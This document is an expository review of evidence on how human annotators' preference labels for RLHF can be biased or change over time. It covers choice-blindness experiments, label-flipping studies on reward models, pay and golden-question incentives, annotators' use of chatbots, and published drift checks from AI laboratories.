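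Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91%. But what they wrote suggests that they were less confused than this figure implies:

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---:|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected response as if they had chosen it | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either response | 35.5% |

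Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected response. Some participants may have noticed a swap and carried on, since nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and many participants probably had no strong preference to remember, since their choices agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. AI models classified most of the justifications.

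The experiment gives a company reason to distrust annotators' explanations, but it does not show that participants' choices were wrong, because the swaps came after they had chosen. For example, an experienced annotator who has started to favour long responses might sincerely say they chose one for its accuracy. Wu did not measure annotation experience and notes that professional annotators may behave differently.

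### Random errors and shared habits

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset after flipping some of the labels at random. None of the labels came from the choice-blindness study. The table shows results for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters.

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently | Correlation of score with length |
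|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

Flipping 10% of the labels hardly affected accuracy, but the resulting model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. The score differences, or margins, also shrank. They halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for this model, and when about 33% were wrong for a larger one with two billion parameters.

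Accuracy is insensitive to random flips because they, like careless labels, move win rates towards 50% but not past it. Flipping 10% of labels has the same average effect as replacing 20% with coin flips, because half the coin flips match the original label. After either change, a response that would have won 80% of comparisons wins 74%, and its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Accuracy depends only on rankings, and the response still ranks first.

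Unlike random flips, a shared habit changes labels in one direction and can reverse a ranking, as in the Berlin Wall example. Wu's results for random flips therefore do not show that reward models tolerate a 10% change in veterans' habits.

Even among artificial flips, the number of wrong labels did not reliably predict the damage. Wu flipped 30% of labels on either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Flipping labels on the pairs with the largest differences changed the smaller model's ranking of 23% of test pairs, while flipping labels on the closest pairs changed 40%. If veterans rely on habit mainly when two responses are close, their labels could do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes.

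Wu says that the correlation between the model's scores and response length rises from 0.16 to 0.39, but those figures come from two different measures. The 0.16 is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which rises to 0.29 and then falls to 0.15 when half the labels are wrong. The 0.39 is a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about which response is better or longer, yet the model still tended to score longer responses higher. That tendency must come from the model or its training procedure, so a company that finds a length bias in its reward model can't assume that the annotators caused it.

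Wu also used the damaged models to select the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained on 50% flipped labels gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but the model trained on the original labels rated those selections no better than random picks.

### Confidence, length and other cues

Experiments had already shown that style can keep people from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to answer either assertively or cautiously. Workers recruited through Prolific marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), though this may be because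 better answers sound more assertive.

A first impression seems to influence more detailed judgements too. When Hosking and colleagues paired prompts with answers to different prompts, workers correctly marked the answers as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The workers were required to have a perfect approval record, but this did not prevent the mistake. The chatbots date from 2023, and the errors of newer ones may be easier or harder to spot.

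More recent results on length depend on what the extra words contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote responses to make them longer, more technical, vaguer, more flattering or more list-like, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average across the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's preferences was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's preferences. People saw little value in padding, but they did not dislike every feature, and they chose flattering responses about half the time.

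Lawyers responded differently to longer documents. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers asked an AI model to write legal documents at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, but with the weaker document replaced by a new version that was longer than the better one. The supposedly better document's win rate in these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

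Suppose that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If length adds $L$ to the better document's win rate and its other qualities add $Q$, then

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

Solving these gives $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$ percentage points, so about two-thirds of the document's original lead over 50% is associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for $L$ is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points. $L$ may not be entirely bias, because the longer replacement may have contained useful analysis that the original lacked.

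In one respect, the lawyers' choices do resemble a rule of thumb, since they varied little with the size of the difference in length. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the longer document 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have favored the longer document without considering how much longer it was.

### Recognising an AI style and liking it

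Annotators who read chatbot responses all day presumably become familiar with the chatbots' style. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) present evidence that familiarity makes people better at recognising AI writing. They asked nine freelancers to decide whether a person or an AI model had written each article. Five often used chatbots for writing, while the other four did not use them or used them only for other purposes.

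On the first 60 articles, the frequent users identified 92.7% of the AI-written ones and mislabeled about 3% of the human-written ones as AI-written. The others identified 56.7% and mislabeled about half, which is close to guessing. The others were still almost as confident, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. The frequent users then judged another 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300.

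The group had received no training or feedback from the researchers, but it was not a random sample of frequent users. Only one of the first five recruits did very well, and Russell and colleagues then looked for four more people with a similar background. Professional editing experience or unusual attention to language could explain some of the difference.

Some cues these experts relied on failed when the AI model changed. One expert looked for words that ChatGPT overuses. On articles by Claude, a chatbot this person had never used, the expert's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 30%. Another expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When a newer OpenAI model used them, this expert identified only 16.7% of its articles, and none after the researchers told the model to avoid typical AI phrases. The other four experts still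 did well. A preference rule that an experienced annotator learned from one chatbot might fail on its successor in the same way.

Someone who spots a typical AI phrase may find it irritating, reassuring or irrelevant. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that an AI model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. They could also list features that made a text seem AI-assisted, such as little variety in words and sentence length. Raters disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly preferring the revised versions.

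In preference labelling, both responses in a pair usually come from an AI model, so knowing this gives an annotator no reason to choose either one. Familiarity with AI style can affect the label only if one response shows that style more strongly and the annotator cares about the difference. If some experienced annotators tire of the style while others come to see it as normal, the effects on their labels will partly cancel out.

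### The missing comparison of veterans and newcomers

None of these experiments compared people by how much annotation they had done. When researchers recorded experience at all, they usually did so to screen participants.

| Study | Participants | Experience recorded or required |
|---|---|---|
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers | At least 100 completed studies, on Mechanical Turk only |
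| Wu | 50 Prolific workers | 95% approval rate |
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific workers | 100% approval rate |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Mostly Prolific workers | 99% approval rate and a test for AI tasks |
| *JudgmentBench* | 51 lawyers | Years of legal practice |
| Russell and colleagues | 9 freelancers | Use of chatbots |

An annotator can have a high approval rate without long experience, and a lawyer with 30 years of practice can be new to comparing AI responses.

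A direct experiment would have veterans and newcomers label the same random sample of response pairs, with the same instructions and the same question, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used much the same design to compare taught rules. The experiment would also need two separate groups of newcomers, because even their reward models would disagree on some pairs by chance. Only a larger disagreement between the veterans' model and the newcomers' models would suggest that experience matters.

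Ten people per group would probably be too few to compare veterans with newcomers. Suppose veterans choose the longer response five percentage points more often, with both rates near 50%. If all labels were independent, each group would need about 1,570 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person labelled 100 pairs and the correlation between any two labels from the same person were 0.05, each group would need about 9,300 labels from more than 90 people. The correlation is an assumption, so a small pilot study should measure it first.

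Wu's results suggest that the researchers should compare the models' margins and rankings as well as their accuracy. They could see which preferences had changed by using controlled pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, confidence or formatting. They would need fact checks and judgements from the chatbot's intended users to find out whether the veterans' model was better, since test labels from either group would favour that group's own model.

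Even then, the models could differ because of who had stayed in the job. To test the effect of experience, a company could randomly assign new recruits to start work immediately or several months later. Both groups would label one random set of pairs at the outset and another when the delayed group was about to start work. The company would also have to pay people who quit to return for the final session, because otherwise the experienced group would include only those who had stayed.

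## How pay and quality checks encourage shortcuts

Most participants in these experiments earned a few dollars for one or two sessions. Professional annotators work under time limits and quality scores that determine whether they get work the next week. Over months, they can learn which labels score well and how little effort they need to pass.

### What annotators are paid for

The most detailed figures on working conditions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, and their invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, included a statement that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so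 the percentages may not apply to the whole workforce. Respondents also included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge AI responses. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week and had been with the same employer for a year.

Payment by the task gives people a reason to hurry. Hourly pay should remove that incentive, but time limits can restore it. A worker at Telus, a large vendor, described spending ten minutes reviewing a video and being paid for only the five that the company had estimated. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, being thorough would reduce that worker's pay to $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired at the time limit and workers got nothing for them. Of the 69% of respondents who had target times, more than half thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. Many skipped tasks or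 passed them on for this reason. If careful people skip the longest comparisons, the labels on those pairs come disproportionately from people willing to judge them quickly.

Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Some said reviewers rejected work without giving a reason. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 31% had been suspended (their text also calls this "nearly a quarter") and 88% of them were not paid while suspended. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a friendly manager intervened.

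Work can also disappear for reasons unrelated to quality. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an essay featured by Longreads (2026). One person Dzieza interviewed had her first Mercor project pause after two days, and managers cancelled it a few days later.

### Rushing

Workers who evaluate AI responses have described time pressure in interviews, but the interviews do not measure how it affects accuracy. A former Outlier worker asked how anyone could read an essay-length response, grade it accurately and write feedback in five minutes. Evidence from other online work is mixed. The image describers whom Hata and colleagues followed became faster over nine months and stayed almost as accurate. Veteran annotators may rush more than newcomers because they know how little they can read and still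 pass quality checks, but this is conjecture.

Some people respond to time limits by hiding how long they work. According to the 凤凰网 version of Dzieza's article, a television writer at Mercor turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the limit, so his recorded times made him look faster than he was. A company that checked its logs for suspiciously quick labels might flag someone who had read everything.

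### Choosing by visible cues

Earlier experiments on preference labels showed that length, confidence and formatting influence people's choices. No study appears to have shown experienced annotators deliberately choosing the longer response to save time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of behavioural research, that people often have no settled preference and construct one from the cues in front of them. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These results suggest that errors in hasty judgements may not cancel out, but they concern harm ratings and do not show that annotators took shortcuts.

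Rules can also encourage partial judgements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google once told its raters to skip specialised responses they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't check the chemistry in an answer can still see whether it is well organised, so the new policy could give more weight to presentation even if every rater followed it honestly.

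### Guessing what others will choose

A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer with no business expertise had marked down their work. Managers advised producing more good work to raise the average, which took less effort than an appeal. A worker in that position has a reason to write what the next reviewer will accept. The interviews do not show how often annotators do this. Unexplained rejections also make it harder for them to learn what reviewers want.

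Companies have also used agreement as a quality test. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's early RLHF project, which filtered workers on agreement, with Anthropic's 2022 project, which did not. Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied judgements from many people would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. In work on crowdsourcing more generally, Liu and colleagues cite several contract designs that compare one annotator's answers with another's.

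The Berlin Wall pair shows how paying for agreement can go wrong. Suppose an annotator has noticed the mistake in the long response and prefers the short one. The platform pays a bonus of $B=10$ cents if the label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If the annotator expects the colleague to choose the long response with probability $q$, the expected bonus is $Bq$ for choosing the long response and $B(1-q)$ for choosing the short one. The advantage of choosing the long response is

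$$Bq-B(1-q)=B(2q-1)$$

With $q=0.7$, the long response earns 7 cents on average and the short one 3. An annotator who would give up $h$ cents to record an honest opinion still chooses the long response if

$$q>\frac12+\frac{h}{2B}$$

For someone who values honesty at 2 cents a label, the threshold is 60%. The pressure is stronger when pay depends on matching the majority of five colleagues. If each colleague independently chooses the long response 70% of the time, the majority chooses it 84% of the time, and the advantage of choosing it rises from 4 cents to 6.7 cents. If people can lose their place on the project for low agreement, far more than 10 cents is at stake.

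The bonus also discourages checking. An annotator who intends to choose the long response anyway gains nothing by subtracting 1961 from 1989.

Annotators can all choose the long response and collect the bonus even if each of them privately prefers the short one, as long as they expect the others to choose the long one. The company then sees perfect agreement, and the reward model learns the opposite of what the annotators think. But paying for agreement can also reward accuracy. Only 40.1% of the newcomers in the earlier example chose the long response, so an annotator who knew this would earn about 6 cents on average for choosing the short response and 4 for the long one. An annotator who has spotted the error may also reasonably expect careful colleagues to spot it.

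Experienced annotators have had more time to learn what their colleagues choose, which would make them better at matching those choices to earn an agreement bonus. No experiment appears to have measured whether preference annotators vote against their own view for such a bonus, so the idea that experienced annotators do this is conjecture.

### Recognising test questions

Platforms often mix in golden questions, which have known answers, to check whether people are paying attention. One Telus worker described weekly ratings based on such quality-control tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check in a preference-labelling experiment with 90 people on Prolific. One kind contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", while the other looked like an ordinary pair of responses.

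People who passed all the checks were more accurate on the remaining pairs than people who failed at least one, and the gap was larger for checks that looked ordinary. Some people may concentrate when they recognise a test and relax afterwards, which could explain the larger gap. However, the researchers did not ask participants which questions they had recognised, and a direct instruction may also be easier to follow than a comparison.

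Liu, Cai and colleagues propose choosing the ordinary-looking checks, or golden questions, from pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain of the answer. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty. Such pairs tend to be easy, so annotators may be able to pass the checks with only a quick look. If the reward model already favours longer responses, the answers to the golden questions may too, and annotators who learn from them would pass the bias on to the next model.

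Adding golden questions makes the score more precise, but it also lets annotators aim closer to the pass mark. If they need 80% to earn a bonus and want about a 95% chance of passing, they must be right about 90% of the time with 20 questions, but only 83% of the time with 500. In the theoretical model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, annotators reduce their effort in this way if the company leaves the pass mark unchanged. Even under a well-designed bonus, their bound on the variance in who passes falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for $n$ questions, whereas with fixed effort it would fall exponentially.

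Annotators can also come to recognize golden questions when the set is small. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred, and cite a scheme published in 2018 for attacking such questions in general crowdwork. Experienced annotators would have the most chances to notice repeats, but no source documents preference annotators doing so.

### Sharing advice

Annotators talk to one another, although confidentiality agreements discourage it. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers shared information and helped one another with problems such as suspensions and lost earnings. According to the 凤凰网 article, Mercor's contractors discuss their projects on public forums and disguise the official code names with a second set, so that a project called "Raven" becomes "Poe". These accounts do not show that annotators exchange answers to test questions or tell newcomers to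 favour long responses.

Survey work shows signs of closer coordination. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that 40.8% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants in one survey had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific. The participants with related addresses may have been working together, or one person may have been running several accounts.

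Shared rules of thumb would make annotators' labels more correlated. They would also weaken any comparison between veterans and newcomers, because a newcomer who reads a forum on the first evening could pick up a rule that took others a year to learn. Both groups would then have the same bias, so they would differ little.

### Using a chatbot

In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Internal rules for ChatGPT evaluation work ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that the agencies that audit for such shortcuts manage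 more than 10,000 contractors. The vendors that collected the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also took steps to keep preference annotators from using AI. These sources document chatbot use in evaluation work but not how common it is.

Time pressure seems to be one cause of shortcuts. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to make a prompt that they would fail to answer, and then asked another whether the result sounded AI-written. Her task was to write difficult prompts, though, not to compare responses.

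Researchers have measured AI use among crowdworkers in several ways. An early study, cited by Xu and Malkin, used a classifier and keystroke records to estimate AI use on a summarising task in 2023. Xu and Malkin looked for copying and pasting in a short survey about drones and asked people whether they had used AI. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* looked for responses that chatbots seemed to have completed. The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched 408 people's ChatGPT histories to the times of their Prolific submissions.

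| Study | Platform | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2023 summarising study | Mechanical Turk | Workers using AI | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Suspected users | 83.7% of 49 |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Prolific | Suspected users | 8% of 50 |
| Study described by Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk | Responses apparently completed by chatbots | 16% |
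| Sehgal and colleagues, December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1.0% of 712,930 |

The Mechanical Turk figures are now only historical because Amazon has closed the site. They also cover different tasks and different kinds of AI use, so they do not form a trend. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in AI use on Prolific over more than three years.

ChatGPT use varied widely among the workers behind the 1% figure. About 68% of the 408 workers had used it on a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. All 408 were regular ChatGPT users, which may raise the estimate. But the estimate could also be too low, because the researchers could not see activity on other chatbots, which three-quarters of the participants also used, and heavy users may have been less willing to share their histories.

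Workers were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that researchers approved or rejected, including all 60 where the instructions visibly banned AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. A preference label is also a fixed answer, so one that follows a chatbot's recommendation looks like any other.

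Researchers sometimes knowingly keep AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones, and six of the 44 had included them without special treatment.

Blocking one shortcut can lead people to another. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a separate group of 51 Mechanical Turk workers and suspected at least 27.5% of them of using AI, far fewer than in the earlier group. But 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

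### When a chatbot's choice counts as a human label

Suppose that newcomers choose the long Berlin Wall response 40.1% of the time when they judge for themselves. If they copy a chatbot's verdict on a fraction $a$ of labels, and the chatbot chooses the long response with probability $c$, its overall win rate is

$$(1-a)\times 40.1\%+a\,c$$

With $a=0.3$ and a chatbot that picks the long response 80% of the time, 52.1% of labels favor the long response, which puts it ahead of the short one. A chatbot that checks the dates might pick the long response only 10% of the time, which would lower its share of labels to 31.1% and double the short response's lead in score from 0.40 without AI help to 0.80. AI help can therefore make a label more accurate, but the company would be wrong to treat the label as evidence of what people prefer.

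At the 1% rate on Prolific, even the chatbot that favours length would raise the win rate to only 40.5%. The risk is greater on a small project, where one or two heavy users might supply a large share of the labels.

Copied labels also make agreement misleading. Ten annotators who consult the same chatbot look like ten independent judges but may provide little more information than one, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for copying. If the chatbot is related to the model in training, the reward model learns that model family's existing tendencies as though they were human preferences. In the records, an experienced annotator who starts using a chatbot would seem to have changed preferences, even if their own opinions had stayed the same.

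### When experience makes people more careful

The same incentives can favour care if an annotator has a good job to lose. Suppose a shortcut saves time worth $s$, has a probability $d$ of getting the annotator removed, and removal would cost future earnings of $V$. Someone who considers only money will do the work properly if

$$dV>s$$

At $15 an hour, skipping three minutes of reading saves 75 cents' worth of an annotator's time. If one shortcut in a thousand leads to removal, an annotator with more than $750 to lose is better off reading carefully. That is a little under two weeks' earnings for the median respondent in the union survey. A veteran with a good record and months of work ahead would therefore read carefully, but a recruit who expects the project to end on Friday would take the shortcut. The calculation changes if platforms remove people at random, as one worker with a PhD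 believed they did, because good work then does less to protect future earnings.

Annotators are motivated by more than money, and many interviewees took pride in their work. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it, but managers moved her without warning to tasks that made little use of those skills. Annotators' experience can help only if the company keeps giving them work that uses it.

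There is little direct evidence that better or more secure pay reduces shortcuts in preference labelling. Sehgal and colleagues found no relationship between AI use and workers' daily submissions, which is some evidence against the idea that the busiest workers cheat most, although daily volume is not the same as years of experience. They also found more AI use on studies that paid more, even after accounting for study length. Better-paid studies may ask harder questions, so this does not show that higher pay causes people to use chatbots.

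An experiment now under way may help separate these explanations. For *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) are recruiting about 3,000 people from Prolific, with comparison groups from other survey platforms. They will measure AI use and performance. The study runs until the end of December 2026. Its participants are completing a survey, so it will not show how annotators behave when they expect to keep the same job for months.

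## What published RLHF data show about changes in annotators

AI laboratories can study changes in annotators more easily than outsiders, because they hold the labels and know who made them. OpenAI looked for such a change in 2020 and did not find one. Since then, laboratories have described how they choose and manage annotators, but they have published little about how individual annotators' labels change over time.

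### OpenAI's drift check in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They warned of "labeler drift", a gradual shift in annotators' criteria both as new people joined and as existing ones gained practice.

To detect changes in annotators' criteria, the researchers included one type of comparison in most batches. Annotators compared a summary from the supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human summaries, with the reference summary that the post's author wrote. If their criteria changed, the share who preferred the baseline might change too. The researchers report that this share stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but give no figures with that statement.

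Agreement rates alone would have been less informative, because they also depend on how hard the pairs are to compare. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, compared with 80% on the easiest.

The result is evidence against a large change in how annotators, on average, judged the baseline against the references. It is much weaker evidence about whether they came to favour longer summaries. Suppose annotators choose the baseline's summary 40% of the time, and it is the longer one in half of the pairs. If they learn to favour length, the rate might rise to 50% in those pairs and fall to 30% in the others, so the average would still be 40%. The researchers had also limited the effect of length by keeping only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so a preference for longer summaries had little chance to appear in the data.

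A change in who was annotating could also have hidden drift in the opposite direction, for example if veterans came to like the baseline less while recruits who liked it more joined the project. A modest change could also be mistaken for noise, because with 500 of these comparisons in each batch, the rates in two batches could differ by about six points by chance.

The project went through four generations of the baseline. The second reward model's training data include 5,404 comparisons of reference summaries with the first baseline and 12,779 with the second. If the drift check used the newest baseline each time, the summaries should have won more often as they improved, so a constant win rate might mean that annotators had become harder to please.

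OpenAI also supervised these annotators closely. New recruits labelled a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10–20% of each person's comparisons came from a common pool. The researchers discussed disagreements with annotators and fired the lowest performers. This feedback may have kept annotators' criteria steady, so the result may not apply to those who work with less guidance. OpenAI also intended some change, since its instructions told annotators that weighing accuracy against clarity was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

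### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in 2022

Two papers from 2022 describe annotators who compared chatbot-style responses: OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about a model called InstructGPT, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | About 40 contractors | About 30 "select" workers |
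| Source | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Basis for selection | Agreement with researchers, and handling of sensitive topics | Sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot |
| Agreement with researchers | Rough minimum of 75% to be hired | About 63%, measured afterwards |

OpenAI's recruitment test suits what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls extension, in which annotators apply the developers' judgement to new cases. The test also meant that recruits started with opinions close to the researchers'. Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

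Roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each, so a habit shared by five of them could affect a fifth of the labels. The workforce changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved. They also suspected that workers who had done the task many times held more esoteric conversations, because the instructions discouraged repetition. Since these workers wrote the prompts as well as judging the responses, experience could change which pairs of responses they saw even if it did not change how they judged them.

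The Anthropic paper also mentions a possible change in workers' standards. When workers compared several of the company's models, the models' scores were closer together than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that the workers might be different people or might have come to expect more after using better models. They did not test these explanations against one another.

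OpenAI came closer to comparing people with and without experience of a project. It hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors, none of whom had supplied training labels. Like the regular annotators, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3. This is some evidence that the regular annotators had not developed very unusual tastes. However, the new group had not taken the screening test, so the groups differed in selection as well as experience. The largest InstructGPT model was also preferred to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, a lead big enough that it could survive a considerable difference in judgement between the groups.

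In another experiment, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on labels from the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, and 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on. Reward models therefore depend slightly on whose labels they learn from. But all the groups worked on the same project, so the test could not reveal habits they all shared. OpenAI did not group annotators by experience, although the same design would have allowed it.

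A change in instructions can also look like a change in values to someone who compares annotators' early and late choices without knowing about it. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### What laboratories have disclosed since

The clearest published trend over time comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), for which annotators made more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs they called "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share they called "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to its improving models, which increasingly produced two good responses that were hard to tell apart.

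That explanation is plausible, but the annotators may have changed too. With experience, they might avoid the ends of a scale, or notice faults in a response that would once have impressed them. Meta also added annotators as the project went on and deliberately collected longer conversations. Showing annotators some first-week pairs again in the last week would have helped separate these causes.

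*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Meta gave annotators systematic feedback and made the prompts harder as the model improved, so a trend across rounds would mix the effects of practice, feedback and harder prompts.

According to the Llama 3 paper, Meta trained the reward model in each round on all the preference labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Late changes in annotators would therefore matter most for DPO. If the six rounds were equally large and annotators acquired a bad habit just before the last one, the affected labels would make up a sixth of the reward model's final training data, but possibly all of the DPO data.

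Little information is available about more recent models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed, found nothing further on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and its follow-up work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that public sources typically omit how vendors assign workers to tasks and what those workers have seen before. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question. None of these sources appears to report how long annotators had worked, or the result of a drift check, for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Companies may have such results and keep them private.

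### Inconsistent annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms

Because the laboratories release so little, outsiders have to rely on public datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues used two of them to study how consistently people rate similar content. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers analyzed only these ratings, not choices between two responses.

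Some PRISM annotators rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases show how badly people can contradict themselves but not how often they do.

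The paper's figures for how often people score similar pairs inconsistently are hard to reconcile. In one table, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent, while in another the figure is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger count is probably based on matching prompts alone, so it would include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

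The paper's two best-known results come from PluriHarms and use another measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$I_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme alike. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much as they would in a random selection, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

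Careful judgement can look inconsistent on this measure. Suppose two people both have a random variance of 1,000. One rates five prompts about self-harm 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, for a ratio of about 0.02. The other distinguishes mild prompts from dangerous ones and rates them 20, 50, 80, 90 and 30, for a ratio of 0.93. The second person scores as far less consistent, although neither has rated the same prompt twice.

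When Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. As the example suggests, this link between consistency and strictness may be partly built into the measure, since someone who rates everything on a theme as harmful gets a low ratio and so counts as consistent. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by 6.6 points.

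The other result was that such filtering reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix with these counts does not explain how they lead to 18.6%. It also gives no results for randomly chosen halves, which would presumably reverse some close votes too.

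None of these data measure annotation experience. The researchers checked whether age, education, politics, social media use and other traits predicted a person's inconsistency, and found that they explained very little. Practice also doesn't always make people more consistent. An annotator who has learned to check dates, for example, will contradict some of their earlier labels.

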